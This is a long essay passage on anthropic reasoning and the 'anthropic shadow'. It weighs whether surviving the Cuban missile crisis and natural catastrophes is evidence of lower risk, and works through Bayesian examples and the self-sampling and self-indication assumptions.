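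By 2014 this explanation was familiar in some circles. In *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold*, a blogger describes a Facebook thread in which someone wondered why a nuclear war had never happened. The most popular explanation, with 17 likes to the next one's four, was that we are much more likely to find ourselves in a world without one. The blogger thought this was a poor explanation.

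The argument is attractive partly because many people's estimates of the risk in each close call, taken together, make the absence of war very surprising. In December 2021 Julia Galef, the host of the podcast *Rationally Speaking*, told the philosopher Toby Ord that she would have put the chance of war at perhaps 25% in many near misses, including the Cuban crisis and the Arkhipov incident. If ten independent incidents each carried that risk, all ten would end peacefully only about 6% of the time. Galef took this as a reason to doubt her estimates, and Ord agreed that they might be wrong.

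In *Nuclear war anthropics*, a blogger asks why neither of them mentioned selection, since survivors should expect the estimates to seem reasonable one at a time but too high in total. The blogger also quotes Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord thinks selection effects have probably not distorted the historical record much, but he warns that only a handful of papers cover the subject. Some people go further and treat the run of luck as evidence that many worlds exist, which they call the nuclear fine-tuning argument.

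Sandberg gives the most explicit model of the Cold War version, adapted from one by Hellman. In the model, international tension is like a ladder, with total peace at the top and a serious crisis on the bottom rung. At each step the world moves up or down with equal probability, and moving down from the bottom rung means a nuclear war that leaves nobody alive.

Suppose a hundred worlds start on the second rung and take two steps each. Fifty step down to the bottom rung first, and 25 of those then fall into war. The other fifty step up first and are safe for now. Of the 75 surviving worlds, 25 stepped down first, so their historians would put the chance of a first step towards crisis at one in three, when it was one in two.

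Sandberg found that this bias is larger when war is more likely and for moves further in the past, because worlds that moved towards danger long ago have had more time to end in war. Survivors can't measure the bias from history, because it depends on the chance that a crisis ends in war, and their history contains no crisis that did.

Sandberg also gives an estimate that ignores selection. Someone who starts with no opinion about the risk of nuclear war, and then learns that seventy years passed without one, should put the risk at about 1.4% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.07% to 4.1%.

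The blog post *"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy* simulated the effect in 100,000 worlds that suffered random disasters, each killing between 2% and 100% of the population. An average observer who knew their own world's history perfectly would only slightly underestimate how often non-fatal disasters happened, because populations soon recovered. When severe disasters also did lasting damage to growth, observers estimated the worst non-fatal ones at about half their true frequency. The results were quite sensitive to the settings, and the blogger presents them as showing that the effect can arise, without claiming to measure its real size.

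### The argument applied to 1962

The strongest version of the argument for the Cuban missile crisis doesn't need the factor of 5.5, or a precise figure for anything:

1. On 27 October 1962 there was some chance, w, that the crisis would become a general nuclear war.
2. Such a war would have left nobody, or almost nobody, to study the crisis later.
3. Nearly everyone who ever looks back on the crisis therefore finds that it ended peacefully, whether w was 1% or 90%.
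4. People who were bound to find a peaceful ending cannot use it to tell whether w was 1% or 90%.
5. The peaceful ending is therefore no reason to think that w was small.

On this view, a historian should judge w from evidence that would have looked the same just before the outcome, such as the submarine's flat batteries, the exhausted crew and whatever Savitsky ordered. If that evidence suggests a 30% chance of war, the historian should not lower the figure just because no war came. Armstrong rejects the fourth premise in *Anthropics made easy?*.

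Sandberg and others go further and argue that our estimates may need to rise. Suppose that severe crises occur in 4% of years, that each has a 25% chance of becoming a war, and that a war kills everyone. Survivors would then find crises in about 3% of years. Over 62 years they would count 1.9 on average, compared with 2.5 if crises occurred at the same rate but never became wars. If each crisis had a 90% chance of becoming a war, survivors would find crises in only 0.4% of years. In both cases they would find no wars. Because survivors see fewer disasters on average than the true rates would produce, they argue, we should raise any estimate based on our own history.

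Most of the dispute is about that last step. The calculations start from known values of P and Q and give what survivors will find on average. Someone asking about 1962 has to reason the other way, from what they found to how large the danger was. Ćirković and colleagues write that the actual probability of a Toba-like eruption is 5.5 times "our initial estimate". This suggests that someone who finds eruptions in 1 period out of 11 should multiply by 5.5 and conclude that the true chance is 1 in 2.

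Thomas finds it hard to work out exactly what that passage means, partly because the paper calls the true chance "a priori" and the frequency in the record "a posteriori", whereas the prior and the posterior in Bayes's rule are both someone's opinions. Multiplying by 5.5 would make sense if, before looking at the record, survivors had no reason to think that eruptions were rare. Thomas and Armstrong disagree with the paper about whether having survived is itself such a reason.

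## The reply that survival is evidence of lower danger

Armstrong's reason for counting survival as evidence, in *Anthropics made easy?*, comes down to one use of Bayes's rule:

Pr(safe | survival) = Pr(safe) × Pr(survival | safe) / Pr(survival).

Pr(survival | safe) is larger than Pr(survival), so by Bayes' theorem the posterior probability of "safe" is higher than the prior. The probability that humanity survived, given that people are now talking about it, is 1 whether or not the situation was safe, but that probability is not a term in the theorem.

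One commenter under the post makes the point with a game show in which nobody dies. Six contestants face a challenge that half of them will pass, and six others face a harder one that only a third will pass. On average, three people pass the easier challenge and two pass the harder one. Someone who interviews only those who passed will find that three in five had the easier challenge, compared with half of all contestants. The interviewer never hears from the people who failed, but that doesn't matter, because the question is how likely a contestant is to have had the easier challenge given that they passed.

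Armstrong later marked most of the post as obsolete because he no longer believes the general theory of observer reasoning he develops in it. His argument about the Cold War comes before that note and doesn't need the theory. But it only shows which way survival should move an estimate of the danger. The anthropic shadow is a claim about the historical record, and survivors who have a record to look at need to know how to combine it with the fact that they survived.

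### A coin, a dog and two planets

Thomas works this out with a variant of the supervolcano model. There is one Earthling in each generation, and an eruption occurs before each generation with probability P. Life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack, the nth Earthling, knows Q and wants to estimate P. He knows from the rocks that eruptions happened in a fraction f of the periods so far. Thomas claims that if n is large, Jack should become confident that P is close to f. Ćirković and colleagues seem to think that P is probably considerably higher.

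The argument starts with ordinary coin flips and changes one feature at a time until the case matches Jack's. Jacob flips a coin of unknown bias many times and finds that a fraction f of the flips are heads. Nobody disputes that he should think the chance of heads is close to f.

Suppose Jacob also has a dog, Gemma, who barks only when the coin lands heads, and then only with a known probability, 1 − Q. In this case she stays quiet throughout. If Jacob had not counted the heads, her silence would be evidence that there were few of them. Since he has counted them, he learns nothing more about the coin's bias from her silence. If there were k heads, the chance that she stayed quiet is Q^k, whether the coin is fair or badly biased.

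The next case replaces the flips with eruptions and the barks with fatal eruptions. Jill is the nth Martian, in a line of generations that faces no risk of extinction. She studies Earth's record from Mars and finds that eruptions occurred in a fraction f of the periods and that life has survived. Her position is like Jacob's, except that a fatal eruption, unlike a bark, changes how many people will ever exist. Some theories of how to reason as one observer among many treat this difference as relevant. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on it, but expects this view to be controversial.

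The remaining difference between Jill and Jack is that only Jill could have looked at Earth and found it dead. If there is an anthropic shadow, it should come from this difference. But they can share everything they know except which of the two each one is. Both know the rules that govern eruptions, the value of Q, the whole record, and that there is an nth Earthling called Jack and an nth Martian called Jill. Each can even know "I am either Jack or Jill". Whatever P is, their shared evidence leaves exactly those two possibilities, and nothing makes either more likely under a high P than under a low one. So Jack learns nothing about eruptions when he learns that he is Jack, and if Jill should think that P is close to f, he should too.

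Thomas argues that Jack is no more able than Jill to know without looking that there had been no fatal eruption. Both know it only because they know how eruptions work and that there is an nth Earthling. Before Jack learned who he was, for all he knew he might have been Jill.

### How the two effects cancel

The same result follows from the formulas. Suppose there have been n periods with k eruptions. The chance that life lasts through all n periods is

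Pr(survival | P) = (1 − P + PQ)^n.

Survival is more likely when P is small, so survival on its own is evidence for a low P, and the evidence is stronger the longer life has lasted.

Given survival, the chance of an eruption in any one period is not P but the smaller number p₀ = PQ / (1 − P + PQ), which came to 1 in 11 in the Toba example. The chance that survivors find k eruptions is therefore

Pr(k eruptions | survival, P) = C(n, k) × p₀^k × (1 − p₀)^(n − k).

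This is largest when p₀ equals the observed frequency k/n, so the record favours a P higher than k/n once we allow for survival. Ćirković and colleagues described this effect.

Someone who has both pieces of evidence has to multiply the two expressions. Every factor of (1 − P + PQ) then cancels, which leaves

Pr(survival and k eruptions | P) = Q^k × C(n, k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k).

Apart from the factor Q^k, this is the ordinary formula for k heads in n flips of a coin. Q^k is the same for every value of P, so it doesn't affect which values the evidence favours. The evidence most favours P = k/n, the observed frequency.

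Suppose, for example, that Q is still 0.1 and a scientist thinks P is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/11. Imagine 100,000 Earths for each value of P, each with a history of eleven periods.

| | P = 1/2 | P = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Earths at the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Still inhabited after eleven periods | 139 | 39,104 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one eruption on record | 54 | 3,855 |
| Share of inhabited Earths with exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |

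Someone on one of these Earths digs down and finds exactly one eruption in eleven periods. That record is about four times as common among survivors on dangerous Earths (39%) as among survivors on calm ones (10%). But inhabited calm Earths outnumber inhabited dangerous ones 281 to 1, so 3,855 of the people with this record live on calm Earths and 54 on dangerous ones, odds of about 72 to 1. The ratio is the same for coins: one head in eleven flips is about 72 times as likely from a coin with a 1/11 chance of heads as from a fair coin.

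### What the factor of 5.5 measures

The factor of 5.5 is the ratio of a known chance to the average frequency that survivors find, and it is correct for the survivors of the dangerous Earths in the table as a group. But if everyone who found one eruption in eleven periods multiplied that frequency by 5.5 and concluded that P was 1/2, 54 of them would be right and 3,855 would be wrong.

Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect, judging a hypothesis by how well it fits new evidence while ignoring how probable it was before. Doctors face the same problem with tests. If fewer than 1% of people with a disease test negative, a negative result is strong evidence that the patient is healthy, but a patient who seemed almost certain to have the disease before the test may still be more likely than not to have it. Jack's base rate comes from life having lasted n generations, which should make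 him think P is very low before he looks at the rocks. The rocks then raise his estimate, as Ćirković and colleagues thought they should, but from near zero to f. If he looks at the rocks first, his estimate goes straight to f, and his survival doesn't change it.

The historical frequency can still be too low. If every eruption is fatal (Q = 0), Jack is bound to find no eruptions, so the historical frequency is zero. That is probably an underestimate, since no chance can be lower than zero. Thomas replies that the same would be true of putting a coin's chance of heads at zero after a thousand tails in a row. Trammell, a commenter in a forum discussion of Thomas's paper, makes the same point about rain. If someone has never seen rain in a place and puts the chance of it at zero, their estimate is almost certainly too low, although rain would not have killed them. The remedy in both cases is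 to start with a prior and lower it as time passes without the event.

The table also assumes an even prior and compares two hypotheses that are far apart. The first choice favours the calm hypothesis, and the second makes the test look sharper than it is. A geologist with independent reasons to think P = 1/2 a thousand times as probable as P = 1/11 would still favour P = 1/2 by about 14 to 1 after finding one eruption in eleven periods. The same record favours P = 1/11 over P = 1/5 by only about 1.6 to 1, so it can't distinguish a risk of 9% from one of 20%. Jack can be confident that P is close to f only when n is large.

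### The planet with the blue sky

Toby Crisford reached the same conclusion two years earlier, using an example in which catastrophes kill no one. *Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford 2022) describes a planet where random catastrophes each have some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. After a million years the sky is still blue. The inhabitants can reason exactly as Ćirković and colleagues did. Planets that still have blue skies have had fewer catastrophes, on average, than the true rate would produce, so people on them who rely on their own history will underestimate the rate.

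The statement about averages is true, but the inhabitants shouldn't correct for it. Once they have counted their catastrophes, a blue sky is equally likely whatever the underlying rate is. They may adjust their estimate upwards because their record is biased, but then they must also adjust it downwards because a blue sky is more likely where catastrophes are rare, and the two adjustments cancel exactly. Crisford had found the shadow argument intuitive, but realised that the same intuition would have misled him about the sky. Burock (2025) generalises this point in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, arguing that the reasoning people call anthropic applies to any set of things selected by an uncertain process, whether or not they are observers.

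If the anthropic shadow is real, existence must differ as evidence from the colour of a sky. Crisford considered two possible reasons for the difference. The first requires a great many inhabited planets and an unusually narrow reference class, so it depends on which observers to count. The second, much like Sober's principle, is that people should reason as if their own existence had been certain.

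The statistician Jonas Moss defended something close to the second view in the comments. Moss distinguished a bird's-eye view, which includes planets of both colours, from a worm's-eye view, that of creatures that can live only under a blue sky. Since a worm will never find itself under a green sky, Moss argued that it should take the blue sky as given and use the probability of its record conditional on that. In the volcano example, this means keeping the expression with p₀ and dropping (1 − P + PQ)^n.

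With one eruption in eleven periods, the worm's-eye likelihood favours P = 1/2 over P = 1/11 by about 4 to 1, while the full calculation favours P = 1/11 by 72 to 1.

Moss also described a case in which the worm's-eye view is plainly right. Someone outside the universe samples one world after another until a world with a blue sky turns up, and shows you only that one. You learn nothing from the blue sky, just as David learned nothing from the survival of people he had picked because they were a hundred years old. Crisford agreed, but thought this case was very different from ours, especially if there is only one world, because nobody kept sampling Earths until an inhabited one turned up.

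### Two guns

Crisford tested the two views with a bet involving two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000, and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, points it at their own head, pulls the trigger and survives. They must then play again, and can keep the same gun or switch.

By Bayes's rule, the player can be 99.9% sure that they are holding the safer gun, so they should keep it. A player who thinks that survival carries no information has no reason to prefer either gun and would switch if offered a penny. Now suppose an outside observer wants to bet on which of two players will survive both rounds, one who always keeps the gun or one who always switches. The player who keeps it survives if they started with the safer gun, which happens about half the time. The player who switches must fire the dangerous gun in one of the rounds, so they survive about once in 1,000 times.

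Moss at first replied that intuitions about probability are unreliable and that the roulette case was no objection, but the bet changed Moss's mind. In the roulette case, Moss wrote, the worm's-eye reasoner treats survival as certain when learning about the guns but not when deciding whether to fire again, which "looks incoherent". A creature that gives a green sky zero probability also cannot consider the sky turning green tomorrow. Moss then added a note to the original comment withdrawing support for its arguments, but was still uneasy about pretending that anyone could have observed their own non-existence.

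Crisford admits that the bet doesn't prove it is wrong to treat existence as certain. Someone could keep the gun and still claim to have no opinion about which gun it is. But a probability is supposed to help people make decisions, and they would have to ignore this one whenever they made a decision. Crisford also gives a version in which we must choose which of two planets in the solar system to live on, knowing that one has catastrophes far more often than the other but not which. The planet we evolved on has had few. Anyone who discounted that record as a selection effect might decide to move to the more dangerous planet.

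A possible objection is that evidence from survival is never useful, whatever it shows. For example, a player might have a revolver with between one and five of its six chambers loaded, each number equally likely. The player spins the cylinder before every pull, earns money for every harmless click, and loses everything at the first shot. Anyone willing to play the first round will be even more willing after a click, so the clicks never change what they do. Only a shot would show them they should have stopped, and a shot ends the game.

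That is true of volunteers but not of someone forced to play. The risk is 50% on the first pull and about 23% after five clicks. A person who thinks the money is worth a 30% risk would have refused to start, but after five forced rounds they should choose to go on. Most people who lived through the Cold War were more like this player than the volunteer, since nobody had asked them whether they accepted the risk.

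### The plan one would make beforehand

Some critics of the anthropic shadow add that a person who ignores the evidence of their own survival will end up breaking a plan they would have made themselves. Suppose a woman is about to face a series of flips of a coin that will kill her if it lands heads. She thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land tails. Before each flip she has to state the probability of heads. The more accurate she is, the more money her friend receives, whether or not she lives.

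Suppose a woman will be killed if a coin lands heads, and the coin is equally likely to be fair or to have tails on both sides. Before the first flip, the probability of heads is 25%. The coin then lands tails seven times. If her survival tells her nothing, she should still put the probability of heads on the next flip at 25%, but Bayes's rule gives 1 in 258, or about 0.4%.

To decide what probability of death to write down in advance for the eighth flip, she can imagine 256 people in her position. About 128 have the harmless coin, and all of them reach the eighth flip. The other 128 have the fair coin, and on average one of them reaches it. Of these 129 people, one has a 50% chance of dying on that flip, so she will write 0.4% if she cares about her friend's money. Suppose she sees seven tails and then says 25%, on the grounds that she couldn't have seen anything else. Her plan already allowed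 for this situation, and she has learned nothing since that gives her a reason to depart from it.

As with Dynomight's dinner guests, death matters in this story only because it ends the game.

The argument is less direct for people born after 1962, who did not exist before the crisis and so could not have made a plan. It would still be strange if an adult who lived through the crisis should update on having survived it, but their grandchildren, looking at the same documents, should not. But extending the argument to the grandchildren requires the further assumption that a person who might never have existed should reason like one who was already alive before the crisis.

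### Two studies of natural hazards

Thomas also argues that two well-known attempts to correct for the anthropic shadow were unnecessary. Both concern natural disasters and leave out part of the evidence.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the yearly chance that natural causes will wipe out our species, excluding nuclear weapons and other human-made threats. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. At an extinction rate of one in 100 million a year, a species would last that long 99.8% of the time. At a rate of seven in 100,000 a year, it would last that long only about one time in a million. The age of our species therefore favours the lower rate by about a million to one.

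They then worry that this may be a selection effect. A species might need a very long time to become able to study its own past, in which case any species that can do so would find that it has a long past. To check, they recalculate, taking it as given that humans became observers at some point. Thomas describes the extreme case, in which becoming an observer takes exactly 200,000 years and we have only just become observers. The chance of finding a 200,000-year past is then 1 at any extinction rate, so we seem to learn nothing about that rate from the age of our species.

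But the fact that humans lasted long enough to become observers is evidence that the extinction rate is low, and the recalculation assumes this fact instead of counting it as evidence. We also know that humans have become observers by now, not just that they do so eventually. When Thomas includes both facts, the likelihood is the original one multiplied by the chance that a species that has lasted 200,000 years will have become observers by then. That chance doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so the strength of the evidence is again a million to one.

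In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom consider cosmic disasters such as vacuum decay. They did not trust life's four billion years of survival as evidence, so they used the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters often sterilised whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster struck. They concluded with 95% confidence that such disasters happen less than once in 2.5 billion years on average, and with 99.9% confidence that the rate is below one in 1.1 billion years.

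*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that a planet's date of formation generally gives no such information. If disasters destroy planets one at a time at a constant rate, a planet has the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers whenever it formed. The objection is weaker for vacuum decay, the case from which Tegmark and Bostrom take their figures, because vacuum decay would also stop new planets from forming.

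Thomas objects instead that the method takes the existence of observers as background and so wastes the best evidence available. Using everything we know about the Earth's history gives the same likelihood as noting that there has been no vacuum decay here in 13.7 billion years. By the same 95% standard, that gives an average gap between decays of at least 4.5 billion years. This simple method, which Tegmark and Bostrom had rejected, gives a more reassuring result than the elaborate one.

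In the forum discussion of Thomas's paper, the blogger Scott Alexander wondered whether this argument proves too much. Most planets can't support life, and the usual explanation of why we live on one that can is a selection effect. He asked why a selection effect shouldn't also explain our living on a planet that disasters have spared. Trammell answered that the Earth's long record is evidence about the Earth. It would be a mistake to infer from it that other planets are hospitable, but every quiet century makes it more likely that ours is a safe planet rather than a dangerous one that has been lucky.

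The relevant risk for nuclear history is also the risk on this planet, but neither study was about nuclear war. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* excludes "nuclear annihilation" from its bounds because that became possible only after people developed the technology.

### When the deadliness is the unknown

In the Supervolcano case, Jack knows Q and wants to find P. Nuclear crises are nearly the reverse, since historians can count the crises but disagree about w. If a general nuclear war would leave nobody alive, Q is 1 − w, so we can't know Q without knowing w.

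Part of the result carries over, because the combined formula separates into a factor that contains only P and another, Q^k, that contains only Q. If someone's opinions about how often crises happen and how dangerous they are don't depend on each other, that person can still estimate P from the number of crises, without correcting for crises that nobody would have survived to count. Thomas could drop Q^k because Jack knew its value. For nuclear crises that factor becomes (1 − w)^k, and it is the part that bears on the disputed question.

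This makes the two guns a closer parallel to 1962 than the volcanoes are. The players know how many times they have pulled the trigger but not how deadly each pull was. By the same reasoning, the peaceful end of the missile crisis is evidence that w was small, and the claim that survivors cannot use it to tell a w of 1% from one of 90% is wrong. A crisis with a 1% chance of war ends peacefully about ten times as often as one with a 90% chance, so surviving a crisis raises the odds of the low figure against the high one about tenfold.

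Survival is much weaker evidence for choosing between risk estimates that people actually defend. A historian who considers 10% and 50% equally likely would put the risk at 30%, and learning that no war followed should lower that estimate to about 24%.

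## How the answer depends on which observers and worlds are counted

People born after October 1962 could not have made a plan before the crisis, and might never have existed if it had ended in war. What they should conclude from its peaceful ending depends on how to reason as one observer among many possible observers. Philosophers mostly debate two rules for such reasoning, and a defender of the anthropic shadow might hope that at least one supports the idea.

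### Rooms and reference classes

*Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell, 2021) illustrates the rules with coloured rooms. There are three possible worlds, each with probability 1/3. World 1 contains one person, in a black room. World 2 contains one person, in a white room. World 3 contains three people, two in black rooms and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room and have to work out which world you are in.

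You can't be in world 2, but the probabilities of the other two worlds depend on which rule you use. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. World 3 has twice as many people in your position as world 1, so it is twice as probable, at 2/3 against 1/3.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you had been picked at random from the observers in the actual world. You would then be certain to be in a black room if world 1 is actual, but would have only a two in three chance of it if world 3 is. The odds are therefore 3 to 2 in favour of world 1, a probability of 60%.

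The reference class is the list of people entered in the lottery. The 60% assumes that everyone is on the list. If only people in black rooms are on it, the lottery is certain to pick someone in a black room in either world, so the two worlds are equally probable. SIA gives world 3 a probability of 2/3 with either list, because adding people in white rooms to the list doesn't change how many people are in your position.

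SSA and SIA disagree most sharply over the doomsday argument, which, according to *The Quantum Doomsday Argument*, was discovered independently by Brandon Carter, Richard Gott and John Leslie, among others. Suppose it is equally likely that there will be a billion humans in total or a trillion, and you know that you are the 45,639,104th. Under SSA, the chance of being in exactly that position is one in a billion if the total is a billion, and one in a trillion if it is a trillion. You should therefore be 1,000 to 1 confident that humanity will end early. Under SIA, the larger total was 1,000 times as probable to begin with, because it contains 1,000 times as many people. The two factors cancel, leaving each total at 50%.

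Isaacs and colleagues give a version that makes SSA look especially strange. A device has a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying all life in 2200, and if it fails, humans will spread through the universe for a billion years. Under SSA, people alive now should be almost certain that the device will go off. SIA also has strange results, since the mere fact that somebody exists would make the odds of there being a trillion universes rather than one a trillion times higher. Isaacs and colleagues say that there is no settled method for such questions, and that every precise theory they know of faces very serious objections.

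### Ninety to one

The answer to the basic question about the Cold War does not depend on which rule is right. Jessica Taylor worked this out in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*. She had at first assumed that SSA would support the anthropic shadow if there were only one inhabited world.

In Taylor's model there is one such world, and a cold war may or may not happen in it. The world also has a latent risk, which is how likely a cold war would be to end in extinction if there were one. The latent risk is either high (99%) or low (10%). All four combinations are equally likely. One billion people live before the time of the cold war, and another billion live after it unless everyone has died. That gives six possible histories:

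| History | Probability | People who ever live | People living after a cold war |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, cold war, extinction | 24.75% | 1 billion | none |
| High risk, cold war, survival | 0.25% | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| Low risk, cold war, extinction | 2.5% | 1 billion | none |
| Low risk, cold war, survival | 22.5% | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| High risk, no cold war | 25% | 2 billion | none |
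| Low risk, no cold war | 25% | 2 billion | none |

Now suppose you learn that you are living after a cold war. Only the second and fourth histories contain anyone in that position.

Under SSA, you multiply the probability of each history by the share of its people who live after the cold war, which is one half in both cases. This gives 0.125% for high risk and 11.25% for low risk, or odds of 90 to 1 in favour of low risk. Under SIA, you also multiply by each history's total population. This is two billion in both cases, so the odds stay the same. The probability that the latent risk was high is therefore 1 in 91, or about 1.1%, under both assumptions.

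Before you learn when you live, the probability of high risk is 50% under SSA and 43.6% under SIA. It is lower under SIA because high-risk worlds are more likely to end early and so have fewer people on average. The SIA figure already reflects some of the evidence from survival, so learning of survival changes it less. After that, both rules give the same probability.

Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow would stay at 50% throughout, which neither rule allows. Taylor points out that the rules' agreement doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because both rules combine them in the same way. If five billion people lived after the cold war instead of one billion, both would still give 90 to 1. The rules can disagree only if histories that are still possible, given what you know, have different populations.

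In this model, the billion people born after the cold war came too late to judge the danger beforehand, but under both rules they should count their survival as evidence, just as their grandparents would.

### Where the rules disagree

Taylor's hypothetical history stops after the second billion people, but real history continues. Suppose that the world will face a second cold war with the same latent risk as the first, and that another billion people will live if it survives. Someone living between the two wars doesn't know how many people there will be in total, but knows that a high-risk world will probably have fewer. The odds in favour of low risk are still 90 to 1 under SIA, but about 63 to 1 under SSA. If a trillion people would follow the second war, the SSA odds fall to about 9 to 1. This is the doomsday argument, in which SSA favours worlds that end soon. In this example, the odds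 never fall below 9 to 1, however long the future might be.

In a forum discussion of Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden pointed out a disagreement that depends on other planets instead of the future. In his example, planets x and y each have one observer in a first period. Each planet then faces a possible catastrophe, and if it survives, it has one observer in a second period. The risk is the same on both planets, either 50% or 10%, and the two figures are equally likely beforehand. You are alive in the second period on planet x.

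If the risk is 50%, there is a 1/4 chance that both planets survive, in which case you are one of four observers, and a 1/4 chance that only x survives, in which case you are one of three. Under SSA, the chance of being the second observer on x is then

1/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 0.146.

If the risk is 10%, the same calculation gives 0.81 × 1/4 + 0.09 × 1/3 = 0.233. The probability that the risk is 50% is therefore 0.146 / (0.146 + 0.233), or about 0.385. Under SIA, only x's chance of surviving matters. That chance is 0.5 if the risk is 50% and 0.9 if it is 10%, so the probability that the risk is 50% is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.357.

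Finnveden expected the difference to grow with more planets but never to become very large unless one also changed the reference class. Extending the calculation bears that out. Each number in this table is the probability that the risk was 50%, after survival:

| Rule | One planet | Two planets | Very many planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| SSA, with everyone in the reference class | 0.357 | 0.385 | 0.413 |
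| SSA, with only second-period observers in it | 0.357 | 0.431 | 0.500 |

These are the same two risks, 10% and 50%, that the historian can't decide between for the missile crisis. If a general nuclear war would have killed everyone, the historian's estimate of the risk falls from 30% to 24% in the first row, and to between 24% and 27% in the second, depending on the number of planets. It stays at 30% only in the bottom right-hand corner. So even if one accepts SSA and thinks there are a great many inhabited planets, the choice of rule changes the historian's answer by two or three percentage points, unless the reference class is unusually narrow.

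### A remnant of the doomsday argument

Trammell, who had been defending Thomas's paper in the same discussion, accepted Finnveden's arithmetic but did not think it showed an anthropic shadow. His explanation is easiest to follow when there is only one planet and the lower risk is zero, so that the catastrophe has either a 50% chance or none.

In the first period, the probability of the dangerous hypothesis is 50% under SIA and 60% under SSA. It is higher under SSA because of the doomsday argument. A dangerous world has fewer observers in the second period, so a larger share of its observers live in the first. If the planet survives, the probability falls to 1/3 under both rules. The fall is larger under SSA because the doomsday argument no longer applies, since an observer in the second period knows that there have been exactly two observers, whichever hypothesis is true.

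With a second planet, that observer still doesn't know the total, because the other planet may or may not have survived. Part of the doomsday argument therefore remains. The probability falls from about 59% to 37% under SSA, and from 50% to 33% under SIA. (Trammell gives 5/8 as the starting figure under SSA, but the sum he writes out comes to 17/29.)

The original claim about the anthropic shadow was that people should learn less from going without a catastrophe than from going without rain. Trammell argues that under both rules they learn at least as much. Under SSA they start out more pessimistic and then learn extra from survival, and the existence of other planets reduces only that extra learning. Finnveden found this argument convincing.

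He had already suggested two reasons to expect the gap to be small in reality, if it exists at all. If dangerous and safe planets exist side by side, your planet's survival is weak evidence about the total number of observers, and the gap disappears. The gap also shrinks towards zero if the reference class contains a huge number of people elsewhere whose existence does not depend on what happens here. He also noticed that the gap would be the same for Jill, Thomas's Martian, who was never in any danger, so it isn't caused by the fact that Jack could not have seen his own planet destroyed.

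### The reference class that would rescue the shadow

The full anthropic shadow, in which survival is no evidence about the risk, appears only in the last cell of the table. It requires very many inhabited planets and a reference class that contains only observers at the same stage of history as you. Fewer planets reach the second period under the dangerous hypothesis, but every observer in this class lives on a planet that reached it, so finding yourself on one is certain under either hypothesis.

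Taylor's numbers also depend on who is in the reference class. If there are very many worlds, all with the same latent risk and all facing a cold war, SSA gives odds of about 48 to 1 in favour of low risk when the class includes everyone. If the class includes only people living after the cold war, the odds are even.

Finnveden called this "kind of a wild reference class", and noted that Ćirković and colleagues never mention reference classes or SSA, so it is hard to say that they had it in mind. Trammell knew of nobody who had argued for it. Even this class doesn't produce a shadow when there is only one planet, so he had to invent a rule that does. Under this rule, one first picks a time at random, then picks a world from those that still have people at that time, in proportion to the worlds' original probabilities. He did not think anyone believed in that rule either.

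One objection to the narrow class is that nobody knows what "the same stage" means outside a toy model. It might mean sixty years after the first nuclear weapon, so many thousand years after the first language, or 4.5 billion years after the planet formed. Each definition gives a different class, because other civilisations that match ours on one would not match it on the others. It is also odd that a person would change class as time passes. Someone would compare themselves with one set of people in 1961 and another in 1963, and the change would erase what they had learned from the crisis in between. Anyone who reasoned this way would also do badly in Crisford's game with two guns.

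Bostrom's own standard also counts against the anthropic shadow. In *Anthropic Bias* he treats a conclusion of this kind as scientifically respectable only if it survives reasonable changes of reference class, and he rejects the doomsday argument because it needs a very inclusive class. The shadow, which he later helped to describe, also depends on the choice of class, since it needs a very exclusive one.

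The blogger Scott Alexander was more tolerant of the anthropic shadow. He thought that any anthropic reasoning might require accepting something weird about reference classes, in which case the shadow could be about as reasonable as the other paradoxes. Trammell replied that a principle that supported the shadow would probably have significantly weirder consequences than either SSA or SIA. That seems right to me only if "weirder" includes being unable to learn from everyday experience, but it is hard to see why it wouldn't.

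### Thomas and the known chances

Thomas wants to keep ordinary beliefs about chance out of this dispute. His argument starts with a version of Jacob, the man with the coin, who knows every fact about the world except which person he is. The chance that he is Jacob is 1 in 10 if the world contains 10 people, and 1 in 100 if it contains 100. So learning that he is Jacob multiplies the odds of the smaller world relative to the larger one by ten.

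If the number of people depends on how the coin lands, and Jacob's degree of belief in heads equals the coin's known chance before he learns his name, then learning it will move his belief away from that chance. He cannot match his belief to the chance both before and after he learns who he is unless he makes a further assumption about his existence, as SIA does.

In *Doomsday and objective chance*, Thomas (2021) thinks a person's credence should match the known chance after he learns who he is. Real people who reason about coins already know who they are, and Thomas argues that it would be unfortunate if they had to work out how a toss might affect the future population before they could call the coin fair. For the bizarre state of not knowing who or when one is, he would "let the chips fall where they may". The paper develops this view into a version of David Lewis's Principal Principle,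 the rule that people should usually match their degrees of belief to the known chances, and uses it to answer the doomsday argument.

The difference would have mattered in 1962 to an official who knew that the chance of a war that would kill everyone was 10%, and who expected ten times as many people to live in total if there was no war. Under SSA, with everyone who ever lives in the class, the official should have put the chance of war at about 53%, only because living in 1962 is less surprising if history is short. Under Thomas's principle the answer is 10%. This is a good reason to prefer his principle to SSA, and the principle also removes what remains of the doomsday argument in Finnveden's case.

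Thomas expects this to be one of the controversial steps in his paper, and a committed believer in the doomsday argument would say that he has simply assumed the argument away.

### Nuclear fine-tuning

So far, counting other planets has only slightly changed what we can infer from survival. Other worlds matter much more in another argument, which uses them to explain why humanity has been so lucky.

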